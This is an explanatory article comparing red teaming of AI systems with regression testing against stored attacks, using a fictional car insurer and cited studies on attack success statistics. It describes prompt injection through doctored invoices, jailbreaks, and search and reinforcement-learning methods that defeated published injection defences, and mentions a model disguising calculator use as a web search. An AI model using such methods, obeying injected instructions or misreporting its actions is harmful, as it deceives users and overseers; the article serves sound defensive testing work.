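# Red teaming of production AI systems compared with regression testing against known attacks

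## What are red teaming and regression testing of an AI system?

Red teaming and regression testing are two ways of checking an AI system for failures. In red teaming, people or programs act as adversaries and look for failures that nobody has recorded yet. A regression test is a stored test that a team reruns after each change to make sure that a fault it once fixed has not come back. Some regression tests replay past attacks, such as a trick question that once got a chatbot to leak customer data. A fixed collection of recorded attacks, kept for replaying, is a known-attack suite.

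### The system around the model

Red teaming and regression testing both apply to a production AI system, which is a model in real use together with its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and human reviewers. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes chatbots, self-driving cars and AI agents as models inside many layers of ordinary software, and points out that attackers target the weakest part, whether or not it is AI.

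Take Tarn Motor, a fictional car insurer with three such systems. A pricing model calculates a quote from the answers on an application form, such as yearly mileage and where the car is parked overnight. A damage-assessment model, licensed from a vendor, estimates repair costs from customers' photographs. A claims assistant, built on a language model hosted by another company, reads emails and documents, drafts replies and recommends payments. A human handler reviews the larger recommended payments.

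An attacker who wants money from the claims assistant can target the language model by typing to it. They can also target the documents it reads, the software that opens those documents, the policy database, the message filter, the payment tool, or a handler who is tired at the end of the day.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft's AI red team found an outdated video component in a video-processing application. An attacker could use a specially made video file to reach the service's internal resources through this flaw, which did not involve the AI model. In another operation, the testers combined several weaknesses. They used prompts in a language that was rare in the model's training data to get the names of internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions,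 and ran the script to extract private data.

The surrounding parts can also help the defender. An input filter may block an attack that works on the bare model, and Sinha and colleagues note that engineers can build a secure system from insecure components if they put the right controls around them. A test of the model alone can therefore overstate or understate the system's weaknesses. Tarn also cannot rely entirely on its vendor's testing. Lawyers writing on InsureReinsure, an insurance-law site, warn that an insurer's own data and modifications may create weaknesses that were not in the version the vendor tested.

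### Where the two practices come from

The "red" in "red teaming" comes from war games. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025), the Prussian army in 1812 adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations in which the red team played the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) traces the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s.

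Computer security developed much the same practice in that decade, when several users began to share one machine. MacKenzie and Pottinger (1997) recount in *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* that RAND staff tried to break into early shared systems for the government. In October 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson told the US Air Force that "tiger teams" had succeeded whenever they tried to get round the controls of existing systems. The panel thought that patching the holes would be difficult, expensive and probably futile.

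Hollingworth, Glaseman and Hopwood (1974), in *Security Test and Evaluation Tools*, described penetration testing as little more than reading through a system's source materials by hand. Even such crude methods found important problems. In *Thirty Years Later*, Karger and Schell (2002) look back at a 1970s assessment of Multics that found serious vulnerabilities, although Multics was more secure than other operating systems of its time. They consider the individual flaws much less important than the demonstration that malicious software could subvert the whole protection mechanism, because it revealed a kind of attack that no list of bugs would have included.

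The US National Security Agency set up red teams for classified systems in the 1980s, and the Defense Department created formal units after September 2001. The Defense Science Board, which advises the department, called the department's record of using red teams "mixed at best". Microsoft founded its AI red team in 2018. The wider AI field took up the term after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and within a year the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then.

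The definition of red teaming became looser when the term moved from security to AI. The *red team* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), taken from a national-security glossary, describes an organised group with permission to "emulate a potential adversary's attack or exploitation capabilities". The group's purpose is to improve an organisation's security by demonstrating what successful attacks do and which defences work in an operational setting. For AI, NIST (2025) defines red teaming as a structured testing effort, "often adopting adversarial methods", to find flaws and vulnerabilities, including unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. This definition no longer requires testers to emulate an adversary. Majumdar and colleagues criticise a different change, from a critical exercise that questions a whole plan to a search for flaws in a model. On their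 view, a red team at Tarn should also ask whether photographs are a sound basis for paying claims at all.

Fred Brooks explained the reasoning behind regression testing in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), in a passage that an SFU course page quotes. He argued that fixes introduce new bugs, so in theory a team should rerun every earlier test after each fix. In practice, a team can only approximate this, and doing so is very expensive. Hartmann (2012) traces regression testing techniques from research in the early 1980s, through industrial laboratories in the 1990s, to software companies generally in the 2000s.

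*Regression Testing Minimisation, Selection and Prioritisation* (Yoo and Harman, 2007) describes the simplest method of regression testing as running every existing test on the new version of a program. Since the set of tests tends to grow with the software, testers look for ways to drop redundant tests, select those relevant to the change, or run the most informative ones first. All three techniques assume that the tests already exist, and the paper treats creating new ones as a separate subject. This distinction is close to the one between replaying known attacks and red teaming.

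Regression testing builds on past failures. Under NASA's *Software Regression Testing* guidance, engineers should store the test that reproduces a defect and keep in the suite any test that has caught an error before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) applies this idea to language models by proposing a frozen suite of important cases and past failures. The suite runs automatically whenever the model version, prompt templates, retrieval ranking or document collection changes substantially. It is meant to catch broken constraints, such as a weakened refusal, rather than differences in wording between runs.

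This is harder for AI than for ordinary software for two reasons. First, the system can change even when its owner does nothing. Yoo and Harman raised concerns about third-party components with hidden internals. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes the modern case, in which a provider updates a hosted language model without announcing a new version and applications built on it start to misbehave.

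The other difficulty is that a language model may answer the same input differently on different days, so one failed test doesn't necessarily mean that anything got worse. *CASPER* (2026) takes up an earlier proposal by Ma and colleagues to track "slices", groups of related tests on which the model does uniformly well or uniformly badly. A single overall score can hide a change in one slice. If twenty of Tarn's thousand stored tests are doctored invoices and all twenty start failing, the overall pass rate drops by only two percentage points.

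### The vocabulary of an attack

A threat model describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. For Tarn's damage estimator, the attacker might be a policyholder with a real dent who wants a larger payout, can take any number of photographs, and sees only the final figure. Bullwinkel and colleagues break an attack down into the system, the actor, the methods, the weakness and the impact. Their actor need not be hostile, since the team also plays ordinary users who run into a failure by accident.

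A white-box tester has full knowledge of a model's internals, while a black-box tester can only send inputs and look at outputs. Tarn's vendor can test the estimator white-box, but a customer with a phone has only black-box access. NIST also describes grey-box cases, such as an attacker who knows a model's design but not its learned parameters. White-box attacks make strong assumptions about what the attacker knows, and testers use them to see how a system holds up in the worst case. Black-box access is weaker, but NIST reports that recent techniques can still fool a classifier with relatively few queries, typically under a thousand.

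An attacker without inside access may also develop an attack on one system and then use it on another. If the attack works on the second system, this is called transfer. For example, a fraudster might tune a photograph against a freely downloadable damage model and then submit it to Tarn.

The tuned photograph would be an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misjudges it, often without a person noticing the change. A faint pattern over a picture of a scratched bumper might change the model's estimate from a respray to a replacement. Researchers often compute such patterns mathematically, but real attackers seem to use simpler methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of fraudulent webpages in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 uncertain cases. The attackers had used simple edits such as cropping, masking and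 blurring.

Attacks on language models usually consist of text. A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as a role-play that gets Tarn's assistant to reveal its fraud-screening rules. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material the model reads to divert it from its task. At Tarn, this could be a repair invoice containing a line addressed to the assistant. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, and uses "direct prompt injection" for cases where the user types the instructions. Prompt injection works because the application combines untrusted text with its own trusted instructions, and language models often fail to keep the two apart.

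Some manipulation needs no technical trick. In strategic adaptation, people change what they report or do to get a better decision from a model. A driver who hears that garage parking lowers the insurance premium may falsely claim to have a garage. Another driver may rent one, which is also strategic adaptation, but honest.

A static attack is fixed in advance, without regard to the target system. Sending the same doctored invoice to ten insurers is a static attack. An adaptive attack changes in response to the target's behavior or defenses. For example, the fraudster reads Tarn's rejection, rewrites the invoice and tries again. Adapting in this way requires access to the target's replies but no inside knowledge.

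A judge, which may be a rule, a model or a person, then decides whether the attempt worked. For the invoice, a rule that checks whether the assistant recommended payment is enough. Deciding whether an estimate for a crumpled wing is too high requires an experienced assessor. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that language models judge simple matters well, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but are less reliable in specialised fields like medicine.

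The attack success rate is the share of attempts that, according to the judge, achieve the attacker's stated goal. If Tarn's testers submit 200 doctored invoices and the assistant recommends payment on 14, the rate is 7%. A fraudster may try more than once, however, and with ten independent attempts at 7% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security*, add that a rate from one session may not reproduce in the next, so testers should repeat their runs, and that comparing rates between different applications is unreliable.

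### The two kinds of test side by side

Suppose a customer sent Tarn an invoice with a hidden instruction, and the claims assistant recommended payment. Tarn's engineers then changed how the assistant handles attachments and saved the invoice as a known attack, which they now replay after every update.

Suppose also that the damage estimator prices each photograph separately and the software around it adds up the results. The software then counts three photographs of one dent as three dents, so the total is wrong even though the model priced each photograph correctly. An honest customer could trigger this failure by submitting several photographs of the same damage. Nobody at Tarn has noticed it and no stored test covers it, so finding it is a job for a red team.

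| | Regression testing with known attacks | Red teaming |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Check that old faults stay fixed | Find failures nobody has recorded |
| Input | Stored attacks | A threat model and a system to explore |
| Who runs it | Usually a program, after each change | Security and subject experts, often with automated tools |
| Output | Passes and failures to set against the last version | New failures, with the steps that reproduce them |
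| Cost | Low per run, rising as the suite grows | High, mostly skilled people's time |
| Repeatability | Same inputs every time, though a model's answers may vary | Low; another team may well find other things |

Penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a computer system, belongs mostly in the right-hand column. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* distinguishes it from red teaming because a red team models an adversary and maps vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. The distinction is not sharp, and the tiger teams of 1972 would fit either description. At Tarn, a penetration test might well cover the web server and the payment tool but not the pricing model.

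A safety benchmark is a fixed set of inputs on which anyone can compare several models, whereas a regression suite is drawn from one system's history. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is not benchmarking, because a benchmark measures kinds of harm that have already been defined. Each can still inform the other. For example, a red team's findings can go into the next benchmark.

A regression test uses inputs that someone fixed before the run began, whereas red teaming looks for new ones. Either can be automated. PyRIT, Microsoft's open-source red-teaming tool, includes both collections of prompts that a tester can replay and attack strategies that search for a way past the target's defences. A person can also replay an old attack by hand. A program that rewords one stored invoice two hundred ways falls between the two kinds of test. It may find a new wording that works, but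 it will not discover that Tarn pays for the same dent three times.

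## What can each kind of test prove?

If the claims assistant passes Tarn's whole known-attack suite, Tarn learns that these attacks, in these exact wordings, failed on this version of the system, but it learns little about other attacks. The engineers took the stored attacks from past incidents, not from a random sample of what fraudsters will try next, so Tarn can't treat the pass rate as the share of future attacks that will fail.

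A successful red-team attack proves that the system can fail. One doctored invoice that gets past the assistant is enough, no matter how many others it refused. A regression test can prove the same thing when a stored attack starts working again.

If four testers spend two weeks on the assistant and find nothing, Tarn knows only that these four people didn't find a way in with the access and time they had. A fifth tester who can read the payment tool's source code might find one on the first morning.

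*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. It compares formal verification with fuzzing, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for faults. A verifier that finishes without a counterexample has proved that no input triggers the fault, but a fuzzer that finds nothing in a year has not proved this. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that AI systems come without the guarantees that formal verification provides.

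Even an attack scored as successful needs checking, because the judge can be wrong. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), human annotators audited an automated judge and found that when it counted a jailbreak as successful, it was right only about 58% of the time for one collection of jailbreaks and 60% for another.

Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that after a prompt produces one harmful reply, a team may not know why it worked or how likely it is to produce another. When they tested an image generator for gender bias, they therefore sent each prompt 50 times.

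### How much do clean runs rule out?

After their fix, Tarn's engineers run the stored invoice 25 times. The attack fails every time. It could still work fairly often.

If an attack has an unknown chance p of succeeding in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that it fails in all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for more than about 30 runs the bound is close to 3/n. The exact bound is 11.3% for 25 runs and about 1% for 300 runs. If the attack worked more than 11.3% of the time, it would fail in all 25 runs less than 5% of the time.

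Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and use it when nobody in a drug trial suffers a suspected side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment doesn't cause the effect. It advises asking how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked for harm. Thoroughness matters for Tarn too, because if its judge detects only 80% of successful attacks, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% after 25 clean runs.

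The 95% level is a convention. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a general formula that works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence the bound is roughly 4.6/n, and 25 clean runs are consistent with a rate as high as about 17%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives an upper bound of 3.6% for zero successes in 100 tries, where the rule of three would give 3%. Its figure is higher because it is the top of a two-sided interval, which allows 2.5% for error at each end. The same study warns about the bootstrap, a common method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data. If every result is zero, every resample is too, and the method returns an interval from 0% to 0%.

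Many regression tests run each stored attack once. By the same formula, one clean run is consistent with a success rate as high as 95%. If a thousand different stored attacks are each run once and all fail, the formula bounds their average success rate at about 0.3%, but any one of them could still work most of the time.

The bound also covers only the wording that Tarn tested. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model paraphrase each of 309 harmful questions in 25 ways, keeping the meaning and using no jailbreak tricks. They estimated how often several models would give a harmful answer. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to the original wording and a 19% chance with the worst paraphrase. So Tarn's stored invoice could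 fail in all 300 runs, and the same request in slightly different words could still succeed.

### Small rates and many attempts

In the earlier invoice example, a fraudster with a 7% chance per attempt had about even odds of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. More attempts can therefore make up for a much lower success rate. At 0.5% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%.

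The table combines this calculation with the upper bound. It assumes that the attack works as often as the clean runs allow.

| Clean runs of one stored attack | Highest rate left open (95% bound) | Chance of at least one success in 500 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 25 | 11.3% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 99.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Tarn would need roughly 30,000 clean runs of a single invoice to be confident that 500 attempts would probably all fail. That many runs may be practical for a short text prompt, but not when a human assessor has to judge every result.

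Whether anyone makes 500 attempts depends on what an attempt costs. Bullwinkel and colleagues say practical security aims to make an attack cost more than the attacker can gain. With a success rate of 0.5% and a payout of £2,000, an attempt is worth £10 on average. That makes repeated attempts worthwhile for a fraudster who can resubmit invoices for free, but not for one who has to buy a new policy each time.

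Angell and colleagues repeatedly asked 313 harmful questions, without jailbreaks, of five models trained to refuse them. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the likeliest next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When its answers varied randomly and it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Engineers sometimes make a model always choose the likeliest next word so that their tests are repeatable. If the live system varies its answers, such a test misses the rare harmful ones.

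The 74% figure is uncertain because the judge's mistakes also accumulate. If a judge wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, checking 10,000 answers per question would produce at least one false alarm for about 63% of safe questions. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is fallible. The direction of their result is hard to doubt, but its exact size is reliable only if the judge's false alarm rate is very low.

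The simple formula also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but *Depth, Not Breadth* found that some forbidden requests succeeded on nearly every try, while many others succeeded rarely or not at all in 100 tries. If Tarn has 200 stored attacks with an average success rate of 0.5%, each might work once in 200 tries, or one might always work and the other 199 never. In the second case, a fraudster who picks one attack at random and repeats it 500 times has a 0.5% chance of success, while a fraudster who tries each attack once is certain to succeed. Tarn should therefore look at each attack's success rate separately.

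Researchers disagree about how to extrapolate from few attempts to many. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) fits a curve to a few attempts per request and predicts the success rate for many. It also finds that an attack that does worse than another on a single try can do better over many tries. *Depth, Not Breadth* tried this approach and found that the assumed spread of success rates didn't match its data, even after an adjustment for requests that never succeed. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the clean power law that earlier work had reported for repeated jailbreaks. A prediction for 10,000 attempts based on 100 therefore depends heavily on the chosen curve.

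For an attacker who can retry, it is right to count an attack as successful if at least one attempt works. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure for other purposes, which requires every attempt to work. If an attack works half the time, five attempts have a 97% chance of at least one success and a 3% chance of all succeeding. The 97% matters to a fraudster with five accounts, while one who has a single chance before Tarn closes the account would want an attack that does well on the stricter measure.

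### How many kinds of failure are still missing?

Rerunning a stored attack can't show how many other kinds of attack exist. Biologists face a similar problem when they catch insects in a rainforest and want to know how many species they have missed. One answer comes from Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good, who worked on the problem while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War.

Suppose Tarn's red team records 400 successful attacks on the claims assistant and sorts them by method, and twelve methods appear exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use a new method is 12/400, or 3%. The estimate treats a randomly chosen success from the 400 as if it were the next one. Its method is missing from the other 399 only if it is one of the twelve, which has a 12 in 400 chance. The 3% is a share of successes, so if one attempt in twenty succeeds,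 the chance that the next attempt reveals a new method is only about 0.15%.

The estimate can be far off when the sample is small. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz for independent draws from an unchanging source. With 400 draws, the guarantee puts the estimate within about 26 percentage points of the true value, at 95% confidence. That margin covers the worst possible mix of methods, and typical errors are much smaller, but Tarn shouldn't present the 3% as precise.

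Böhme brought this reasoning into software testing by treating each generated input as an animal and each path through the program as a species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested a widely used image-processing library. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had each been reached by only one input. Dividing 447 by 63.6 million gives a chance of about 7 in a million that the next input will take a new path. After 24 hours the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer had found no crash, and a crash would have counted as a new species, so the figure is also an upper limit on the chance that the next input causes one. This partly answers Dijkstra, since a tester can estimate the remaining risk without proving that it is zero.

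The number applies only to inputs that this fuzzer could generate from its starting files. It also depends on the fuzzer continuing to search in the same way, but modern fuzzers adapt as they run. In Böhme's example, an extrapolation made after 10 minutes predicted that the fuzzer would have run 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes. The true figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer had used its earlier results to reach new parts of the program. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls this adaptive bias, meaning that the chance of finding a particular error rises during the search, and introduces new estimators to deal with it.

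The 3% estimate is much less reliable against a human adversary, because it assumes that future attacks will resemble the red team's tests. Suppose all 400 of the red team's successes involved text in invoices, and Tarn has blocked every method on the list. A fraudster whose invoices keep being rejected may switch to photographs or phone calls, and the next success would then almost certainly be of a new kind.

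Two less obvious problems can also distort the figure. First, when one tester tells the others about a method that worked, they will use it too. The method then no longer appears only once, so the estimate falls even though nobody has explored anything new. Second, the estimate depends on what Tarn counts as a separate method. If it counts every wording, most of the 400 may be one-offs, whereas none will be if it sorts them only into emails and attachments.

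*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the idea from situations testers have never seen to those they have seen too rarely. If Tarn has tested only one photograph of a hail-damaged van, it has technically covered hail-damaged vans, but it has little evidence that the damage estimator handles them.

### Forecasting rare failures

Red teaming finds failures efficiently because testers concentrate on inputs that are likely to cause them. For the same reason, a red team's success rate isn't the failure rate in ordinary use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this point about automated red teaming in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. It can find a failure without showing how likely that failure is under any stated mix of inputs. They instead fix the mix first, then estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and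 one in ten of those produces a very long answer, the chance of a very long answer is one in a hundred. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models would produce excessively long answers. But their prompts came from an artificial distribution, and they warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the most dangerous queries in a test to forecast the risk from a much larger set. They estimate each query's probability of producing the bad behavior, even if the query never produced it during testing. The highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so the researchers fit a line to the ten highest and extend it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the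 true risk.

A factor of ten is a lot if Tarn is deciding whether to expect two fraudulent payments a year or twenty, but a forecast that rough is still much better than assuming a clean test means zero risk. The forecasts also assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt to the model, which their experiments didn't cover. They also say that a deliberate search for failures can find cases too rare to matter in practice and miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

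Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed to measure a single query's risk. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become common, sample its answers, and then correct for the change. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely than the original to give an answer, that answer counts for a thousandth as much. With 500 samples they can estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, where ordinary sampling would usually find no harmful answers. The method requires access to the model's internals, so Tarn couldn't use it on its hosted claims assistant, although the company hosting the model might be able to.

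OpenAI has tried using real conversations to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the final reply and had the new model write another. They counted 20 kinds of misbehavior in the new replies and compared the counts with what happened after release. The typical forecast was within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

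One comparison relevant to known-attack suites tested replayed conversations against OpenAI's set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When the real rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 92% of the time. The prompts did so 54% of the time, little better than chance. They may still be good for checking whether an old fault has returned, but they were a poor guide to how often users would encounter it.

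The replay method also had failures. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, but the real figure was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts did no better on average than assuming that nothing would change. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore treats the method as a supplement to red teaming.

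### Failures that nobody has defined

All of these estimates need a judge that can detect the failure. When Tarn pays three times for one dent shown in three photographs, a judge that checks the damage estimator's prices one at a time will pass all three. Testing more photographs won't help until somebody realises that the triple payment is a failure.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is not safety benchmarking, mainly because new abilities can bring harms that nobody has defined yet. When language models became more persuasive, the team asked how a scammer might use one. They jailbroke a model, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting system could hold a scam conversation aloud. A benchmark of written replies might have caught the model agreeing to help, but the team wanted to learn how a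 scammer could combine the model with ordinary tools to deceive a person in conversation.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also argue that the harm a model can do depends on where a company uses it. The same language model is riskier when it summarises patient records than when it helps someone write fiction, and no single set of benchmarks covers every use. Their evidence is a series of cases from their own work, with no controlled comparison of the two methods. It supports the claim that red teams can find new kinds of harm, but it is not enough to estimate how often they do or how many they miss.

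They concede that benchmarks make models easier to compare and take much less human effort, and they consider the two methods complementary.

Red teaming and regression testing also overlap somewhat. Williams and colleagues had an automated auditor read the replayed conversations for misbehavior that wasn't yet on their list. In a retrospective test on GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which was new at the time. The conversations were old and nobody had written them as attacks, but the auditor could find something new in them because it wasn't limited to known categories.

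## How much do tests with known attacks understate the risk from new ones?

Several research groups have compared recorded attacks with newly developed ones on the same system. In some comparisons the new attacks succeed no more often than the recorded ones, and in others they succeed up to 98 percentage points more often. A system's score on recorded attacks is a poor predictor of this difference.

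### New attacks on an improved model

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes one of the cleaner experiments. CAISI developed new attacks with the UK AI Security Institute and targeted an AI agent running on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The agent ran in AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates office work, travel booking, Slack messaging and banking. Each test is a prompt injection, like Tarn's doctored invoice. A user gives the agent a legitimate task, and the attack succeeds if the agent carries out a harmful task hidden in an email, file or web page.

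The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted the recorded attacks much better than the previous version. If Tarn had rerun a known-attack suite after such an update, it would have seen a clear improvement. The red teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random subset of the office tasks and measuring them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest recorded attack.

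The set-aside tasks matter because an attack tuned on one task may only exploit a quirk of that task. The new attacks also worked in the travel, Slack and banking environments, although the team hadn't developed them there. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without knowing the target environment in detail. A fraudster might therefore practise on a home-made assistant that uses the same language model before sending Tarn anything.

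AgentDojo's original tests also left out some kinds of harm. CAISI added attacks that try to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send out the user's data in bulk, or email a personalised phishing link to everyone the user is meeting. The agent often complied with all three. Rewording the old attacks would not have revealed this, because none of them had these goals.

CAISI then attempted five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If each attempt had a 57% chance of success on every task, 25 attempts would almost certainly have succeeded on all five, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. Success rates varied widely between tasks. The agent often ran a malicious script, but the attack that stole files in bulk worked less often.

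Using new attacks and repeating attempts can each raise the success rate. The jump from 11% to 81% seems to come from using new attacks, since AgentDojo scores each attack on a single attempt. Other studies don't separate the two effects as well.

### Twelve defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had shown near-zero attack success rates in their designers' own tests, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

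Some of these defences add text to the prompt, for example by repeating the user's request after an untrusted document so that the model keeps following it. Others train the model on examples of attacks, or use a separate model to filter its inputs or outputs. Two rely on something the attacker doesn't know. One of these, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions anyway, the instruction behind them probably came from the document.

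Every attack followed the same cycle, in which the attacker proposes some inputs, scores how the system reacts, keeps the most promising inputs and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways:

- **Gradients.** A program with access to the model's internals calculates which changes of wording would push the model towards the forbidden answer. Nasr and colleagues consider this unreliable for text and used it on only one defence.
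- **Reinforcement learning.** An attacking language model receives a score for each attempt, and a training program adjusts it to score higher.
- **Search.** A language model rewrites the best earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries for each scenario.
- **People.** More than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Known attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against a defence that repeats the user's request, but attacks found by search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, rose from a reported 2% to 96% with new attacks. Attacks found by reinforcement learning succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks.

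Two defences did somewhat better. PIGuard, a filter, let through 71% of the search attacks. MELON let through 76% when the attacking program had no information about it, but 95% when the program had a full description of MELON.

The results also varied by model. The table shows the share of AgentDojo scenarios in which one recorded attack template succeeded and the share in which search succeeded.

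| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, recorded | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, recorded | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Repeating the user's request | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in eight configurations, including three that the table leaves out. The recorded template scored 0% in all eight, while search scored between 47% and 81%. Tarn can't correct for this by multiplying its known-attack score by some factor, because the same score of zero occurred alongside very different search scores. Nasr and colleagues expect a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but haven't shown it.

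The table exaggerates the effect of novelty. The recorded figures come from a single template, and a suite with hundreds of varied attacks would probably have caught more. A search also counts as successful if any of its 800 queries works, but successful searches usually needed far fewer, with a median of 13 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no defence and 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

An attacking program can also learn to exploit flaws in the judge. Against one defence, it got a high score by repeating a phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

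The contest and the search overlapped in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in all of them, while the search succeeded in 69%, but this compares one search run with what was usually a few hundred people. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. Most submissions failed, and only 0.2% to 0.3% worked against GPT-5 Mini when it had the defence that repeats the user's request. A typical fraudster would therefore do much worse than a motivated crowd, but others can copy a working attack once one person has found it.

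### Why training on recorded attacks didn't generalise

Training a model on past attacks seems like a sensible use of a known-attack suite. If Tarn has 500 doctored invoices on file, it could train the claims assistant on them, paired with the correct responses, and hope that the assistant learns to resist new ones.

The three defences of this kind that Nasr and colleagues tested trained models on attacks generated in advance, partly from hand-written rules. The attacking model often got past them by making its text look like instructions from the system's operator. Researchers had seen the same failure in image recognition, where training on altered images prepared in advance gave little protection against new alterations. Generating fresh attacks against the current version of the model throughout training worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of alteration used in training.

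*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing defences judge whether text resembles an injection. An attacker can rewrite that text. If most of Tarn's 500 invoices contain a blunt command to approve the claim, a model trained on them may learn to suspect blunt commands and miss the same request worded like a routine office note. The attacker can't change what the handler asked the assistant to do, though. If the handler asked only for a summary, no wording in the invoice makes a payment part of that task.

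They first tried a more obvious fix, training the model on new attacks generated by a second model. This attacker was rewarded for every success, so it settled on two templates that worked and kept producing variations of them. Training on its output still made the defended model, a small open one called Qwen3-4B, less vulnerable overall. The average success rate across five unfamiliar families of recorded attacks fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of an adaptive search fell from 57.5% to 40%. However, the success rate of one unfamiliar family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. Training on attacks can therefore give some protection beyond the examples, but far less than the scores on familiar attacks suggest.

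### A comparison on two small models

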